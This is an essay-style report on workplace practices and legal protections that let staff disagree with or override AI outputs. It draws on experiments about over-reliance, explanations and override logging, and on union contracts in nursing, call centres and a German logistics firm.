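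Most of these rights belong to the person the decision is about. A professional who has to follow an output has much less protection, even though she may be the first to notice that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding an output should not harm a professional's career. The AI Act requires a hospital to give overseers authority, but it does not specifically protect a nurse whom the hospital disciplines for using it.

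General laws fill part of the gap. California, for example, forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care. This law could protect Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse, if she reported that sepsis alerts were causing needless blood tests. It would help her less at the bedside, where she had to decide whether to follow the alert before anyone could investigate a complaint.

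The Platform Work Directive gives professionals the clearest protection. It requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their automated systems the authority to override decisions, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing that job. Once a country has adopted this rule, an employee who reinstates a courier against the software's advice will have protection that Adam Hart lacked when he refused to give his patient fluids.

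## Deployment practices that keep disagreement possible

Even if no law requires it, an organisation can protect disagreement by changing when staff see an AI output, what they record when they reject it, and who else can examine the data. Researchers have tested some of these practices in experiments, mostly on people who risked nothing by disagreeing. The evidence from real workplaces comes mainly from case studies and union contracts.

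### Recording a judgement first

Someone who sees an AI output before making up their mind may never form a view that conflicts with it. One remedy is to have them record their own judgement first. At the home-care agency, the branch manager would write down how long she expects a visit with a hoist to take before seeing the software's figure of twenty-five minutes.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing early seems to have made them more stubborn without making them more discerning. It did not slow them down, though, which answers the common objection that recording findings first takes longer.

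In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. They tested a chatbot that compared its diagnosis with the clinician's. Clinicians averaged 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% when they used only ordinary resources. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, so having clinicians go first may make little difference to average accuracy.

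A first judgement is still useful as a record. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions and change their minds in 100 of them after seeing the output, correcting a mistake in 70 and making one in 30. The software helps overall, but the organisation can study the 30 mistakes that its staff would have avoided alone. Without the first judgements, staff would appear to have agreed with the software from the start in those cases.

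The main drawback of requiring people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is the extra effort. People who know the answer is about to appear may enter a careless guess, so an employer might do better to require this step only for serious decisions and for a random sample of the rest.

### Prompts to think again

Other designs interrupt people who would otherwise accept an output without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) called this "cognitive forcing". The study's 199 participants were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation.

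However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. An employer that introduces these designs should therefore expect complaints and may see the least improvement among the staff who need it most.

A later experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, was less encouraging. In it, 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then with a chatbot's advice. Some saw a warning that the advice might be wrong, some saw its uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw the reasoning without a final answer. These changes generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the advice. They made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but someone who trusts all advice a little less will also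 reject good advice.

Feedback looks more promising. Feedback and payment together made Shaw and Nave's participants more selective about which advice they followed. But an employer has to find out who was right before giving feedback. The care agency would have to time some visits without rushing the worker, then tell her and her supervisor the results.

### Explanations and confidence displays

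Explanations, which vendors often offer as the remedy for blind trust, can make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People who saw the system's explanations did no better with its help than people who saw only its confidence.

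*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a similar result among 457 hospital clinicians. Without AI, they diagnosed written cases with 73.0% accuracy. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when shown with an image of what the model had relied on. The difference of about two points could be due to chance, even though the images showed that the model relied on irrelevant features.

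Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) used mazes for which an AI system proposed an exit. People could verify a highlighted route faster than they could solve a difficult maze themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a chatbot. But participants relied less on incorrect answers if the chatbot supplied sources or if its explanation contradicted itself.

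To the care worker, "similar clients average twenty-five minutes" would sound reasonable but be hard to check. A list of the visits behind the average would let her see that none of them involved a hoist. The list costs the agency more, because someone has to remove other clients' names and the care worker needs paid time to read it.

Confidence displays have a related limit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it was likely to be right. The scores did not improve the decisions people made with the model, perhaps because the same cases tended to be difficult for both. When a score is low, the branch manager still needs another source of information to consult.

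### Overrides that need a reason but carry no penalty

An employer can avoid penalising justified overrides by letting staff override freely as long as they record why. Together, the reasons can reveal a fault that no single case would show. If 40 of 60 overrides at the care agency mention hoists, the agency should change the time allotted for hoists, which would also help workers who never objected.

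Recording overrides also lets someone check whether they were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 drug-safety alerts from ordinary rule-based software. Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital with figures like these could remove many of the allergy alerts and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss. A single target for overrides would either discourage appropriate overrides of allergy alerts or encourage inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts.

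Having to give a reason also discourages people, even when nobody punishes them. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Doctors who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics don't treat had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the comparison group, so the requirement probably accounts for about seven points of the drop.

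That was a good result because the computer was nearly always right about those antibiotics. If an AI output is often wrong, the same small obstacle of having to give a reason will suppress justified overrides. An employer can reduce this risk by accepting reasons of a few words, or by sometimes also asking staff for a reason when they follow the output.

How managers use the record matters as much as what it contains. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes customer-service workers who sometimes thought the AI's recommendations were wrong. Those who could act on their own judgement felt more in control of the quality of their service than those who could not. Some employers used the AI's assessments of calls only for coaching, and workers could adopt the suggestions that made sense. Others used them in performance reviews, where the context was often lost and the results seemed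 more arbitrary. This evidence is about how workers felt and does not show which employers got better service.

### Showing the whole conversation

When someone cites a chatbot, the other side usually sees only the part that helps the person citing it. A workplace or university could require anyone who relies on such an answer to share the model's name, the full conversation, any earlier attempts and any standing instructions they know of.

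There is little direct evidence on this practice, but research on leading questions gives good reason to expect it to help. If the supervisor shares the question he asked about the warning, the care worker can see that it left out the hoist, add it and ask again. A different answer would show both sides that the dispute depends on the hoist, though it would not settle the dispute.

A rule that people must share their AI conversations could expose a client's medical details, and people who expect to share their questions may stop asking honest ones. The rule should therefore cover only answers that someone chooses to cite. A worker who privately asks a chatbot whether she is being unreasonable should be able to keep the reply to herself. The rule is also hard to enforce on personal accounts, where users can delete attempts that went badly.

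### Giving both sides the same data

People who object often lose because the other side holds the records. The care agency could show the worker the same screen her supervisor sees, with her visits sorted by client and a way to correct mistakes. She would find the twenty hoist visits in a minute.

A survey of 1,634 American union members gives some indirect support for this. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked members about the terms in their contracts on software that tracks or manages them. Members who reported a right to see the data, to correct it, or to receive notice or an explanation felt they had more influence over technology at work. A right to dispute decisions made with the data was not linked to feeling more influence.

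A right to dispute may still be useful despite this result. The survey asked about influence over how technology is used, and a worker could win a dispute about her own warning without gaining that influence. The answers also reflect what members believed their contracts said, and workers who already feel influential may know their contracts better.

A worker who has the same access to data as her employer can still be at a disadvantage in a dispute. The employer has analysts and paid time, while she may have to study the data at home after a shift. Some records also concern other people, such as colleagues whose scores she would need for comparison. A union or another trusted representative can examine those records for her without showing them to everyone.

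### AI that argues for the minority

None of these measures helps someone who has good evidence but is afraid to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI could speak up instead. In the experiment, 96 people in South Korea worked in 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group spent 20 minutes on a decision such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. The junior believed that the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay.

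Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI system regularly questioned the majority's view. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also posted the junior's objections |
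|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Rated the discussion overall (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although it was meant to make them feel safer. Interviews suggest two reasons. First, juniors watched the group dismiss the ideas that the AI system posted for them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors could do this without being openly rude to a colleague. Second, juniors had more to do, because they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI system and wait up to eight messages for it to post.

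Juniors typed more with the private channel, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The AI's own objections worked better. Juniors were more satisfied with them, and one reported feeling less like the only person who stood out. Across the experiment, though, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

Several juniors worried about authorship. One complained that the AI had expressed an idea "too formally", and another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. These worries would be more serious at work. If an AI system gives a doctor a nurse's objection in its own words, she may get no credit for being right, and may have to defend claims she did not make. Colleagues may also feel deceived if they later discover that some of the AI's opinions came from her.

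Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI system, and they were playing a role for 20 minutes. Someone who could really lose her job might value anonymity much more. The tasks also had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether the objections led to better decisions. On this evidence, an organisation could reasonably have an AI system question every proposal, but it should not treat the system as a substitute for protecting people who object under their own names.

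Companies also use AI to collect employees' concerns. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes a randomised trial of this with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. One group would talk to an AI agent every week, another would have surveys and a human coach, and a third would have no organised way to speak up. The researchers suspect that AI may be better at turning suggestions into improvements but worse at making people feel heard. The paper, which a conference accepted for presentation in October 2026, has no results yet.

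### Discussion before rollout: the BioButton

Staff can sometimes object to a system before it goes into use. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks a patient's heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone-marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who had followed a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, was also a union representative. Before the rollout, she asked for a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders, as the union's contract allowed, Scientific American reports.

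The nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. By Beebe's account, the leaders had few clear answers. They said it could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature or breathing come late in such a stroke, after signs the device didn't measure, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking.

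UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after about a year. It said it had tested the device alongside its existing monitors and the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did.

These accounts don't show that the union's discussion caused the hospital to drop the BioButton. The hospital might have run the same trial and reached the same conclusion anyway. But the discussion put specific objections on record before anyone knew the results. The trial also compared the device with what staff could already do, which would have been impossible if the hospital had replaced its old monitors on the first day.

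### What nurses' contracts now say about AI

Nurses have since negotiated rights that go beyond discussing a device the hospital has already chosen. A contract covering 25,000 nurses at the University of California took effect in November 2025 and runs until January 2030. According to the union's summary in *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract* (Becker's Hospital Review), it ensures that nurses take part in selecting and designing new technology, including AI.

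In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh approved the hospital's first agreement on AI, which the union says protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that 99% of the nurses who voted had authorised a strike eleven days earlier. Pay and staffing were also in dispute, so the vote does not show that the threat of a strike won the AI clause. But Hertel-Fernandez found that members were about seven percentage points more likely to report contract terms on automated management if their union had prepared to strike, and the same was true if it had invited members to bargaining sessions.

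Even with a promise to protect clinical judgement, a nurse needs to know whether she can depart from an alert immediately, whom she has to tell, and who decides afterwards whether she acted reasonably. Healthcare Brew reported that 29% of nurses in National Nurses United's 2024 survey said they could not override AI with their own judgement.

Some unions also want legislation on these questions. California's legislature has passed a bill, AB 2575, that would affirm health workers' right to override AI without fear of retaliation. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United urged the governor to sign it.

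Most workers have much weaker protection than these nurses. TechEquity (2025) notes that American labour law favours employers and limits workers' access to unions. Even among the union members in the 2025 survey, only 38% said their contract had any term on automated management, and 42% did not know whether it did. Workers can't use a right they don't know they have, so a union that wins such a term also has to teach its members about it.

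### Call centres and the search for mistakes

Call-centre employers have monitored workers closely for decades, so call-centre contracts are a useful guide to what unions can achieve. *Contested Automation* (2026) analyses how call-centre unions contest the effects of algorithms and AI on job quality. Sean O'Brady, who studies the same subject at McMaster University, describes some of the resulting protections in an interview, *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026). Some agreements restrict managers' use of performance data for discipline, and one forbids them to search calls for keywords. In cases his team studied in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor teams but not individuals.

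O'Brady also explains how AI can weaken the protection in many union contracts that allows dismissal only for "just cause", meaning a fair and sufficient reason. When managers brought up a bad call, the union used to be able to reply that the worker had good figures for the rest of the year. An employer that wants to get rid of someone, perhaps because she complained, can now search AI transcripts for every mistake she has made. Arbitrators, who rule on such disputes, often do not see this evidence as targeted.

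Suppose an excellent worker takes 1,000 calls a month and makes a mistake in 2% of them. A manager who listens to ten random calls has an 82% chance of hearing no mistakes (0.98¹⁰). An AI search of all the transcripts would find 20. The worker needs to know how many mistakes the same search would find in her colleagues' calls, and why the manager searched hers. Checking the AI's accuracy would not help her, because all 20 mistakes may be genuine.

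A contract could therefore require the employer to run any search on everyone in the team, or on a random sample it chose before the dispute began. Searching everyone means more surveillance of people whom nobody suspects. A random sample avoids most of that but may miss a rare and serious mistake, such as abuse of a customer, which the employer could still investigate after a complaint.

### A works council's agreement in Germany

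Under German law, employers need approval from the works council, which employees elect, before introducing any technology that can monitor employees' performance. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) describes a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that wanted to use wearable sensors and AI to analyse manual work. The software classified movements such as walking, lifting and bending, and then calculated walking distances and waiting times.

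The company and its works councils tested the system at four sites before agreeing on rules. The rules let employees refuse to take part, allowed the company to use the data only anonymously, and banned measurement during breaks. The software could monitor individuals in real time, but the agreement prohibited this. Managers also promised not to cut staff. Under these rules, a supervisor cannot cite the system against a particular worker, so workers have no individual scores to contest.

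Workers had some power while the company was collecting data, because it needed them to wear the sensors and work normally. Those who distrusted the system left the sensors off or deliberately slowed down. Many called themselves "lab rats". Workers eventually accepted the measurements mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood their purpose.

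They lost this influence once the company had its data. Engineers, data scientists and local managers interpreted the results and proposed changes to layouts, machines and shelving. The company held no workshops where workers could respond. If a worker's "unnecessary" walking was how she checked a faulty conveyor, she had no organised chance to say so before the engineers redesigned her route.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that such systems can concentrate knowledge among experts even when they are not used for surveillance. They conducted 16 formal interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists at the companies involved, but spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit. Evidence from a single company also cannot establish how common the pattern is. Still, the agreement's weakness is fairly clear, and a works council could address it by negotiating for workers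 to take part in the analysis as well as for limits on the data. Their participation would take paid hours away from production and slow down some improvements.

### Auditing an appeal route

An organisation that adopts all these practices still needs to find out whether people use them. Many organisations count appeals and how many succeed, but these counts can be badly misleading. Suppose two departments each make 1,000 decisions based on AI outputs. Independent reviewers re-examine every case without seeing the output or the original decision, and find 80 errors in each department. Every successful appeal concerns one of these errors.

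| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found by blind re-review | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals | 2 | 60 |
| Successful appeals | 1 | 30 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of errors corrected | about 1% | about 38% |

Department A leaves 79 errors in place and Department B leaves 50, but a report that gave only the reversal rate would make them look equally fair, because both reverse half of all appeals. Department A might even look better to its managers, because it receives so few complaints.

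The re-review can also show where each route fails:

share of errors corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose both appeals in Department A and 40 of the 60 in Department B challenged wrong decisions. In Department A, only 2.5% of wronged people appealed, and half of those won. In Department B, 50% of wronged people appealed, and 75% of those won. Giving Department A perfect appeal reviewers would correct one more error. If half of its wronged people appealed, its current reviewers would correct 20 errors.

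A low number of appeals does not prove that people are afraid to appeal. A third department might have only two appeals because it made only two errors. To tell it apart from Department A, someone has to review decisions that nobody appealed. Reviewing all of them takes a lot of work, but a random sample of 200 from Department A would contain about 16 errors, give or take seven or eight, which is accurate enough to show that one successful appeal is far too few.

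The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 920 correct decisions, they will add about 18 false errors to the 80 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every error the first one reports and a few of the decisions the first one approved.

Other records can show why people stay silent. If staff privately log 50 disagreements with AI outputs but make only two formal appeals, they noticed problems and chose not to pursue most of them. If they log none and reviewers find 80 errors, the staff may not have known enough to object. The organisation should also check whether people who appeal fare worse afterwards than similar colleagues who don't, for example by losing shifts. In a small team these figures could identify people, so someone other than the team's manager should hold them.

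Reviewing the files again will miss any fact that nobody could enter in them. If the care agency's records have nowhere to note a hoist, the reviewers will probably approve the twenty-five minutes too. They need to phone some of the workers who never appealed and ask what happened on the visit.
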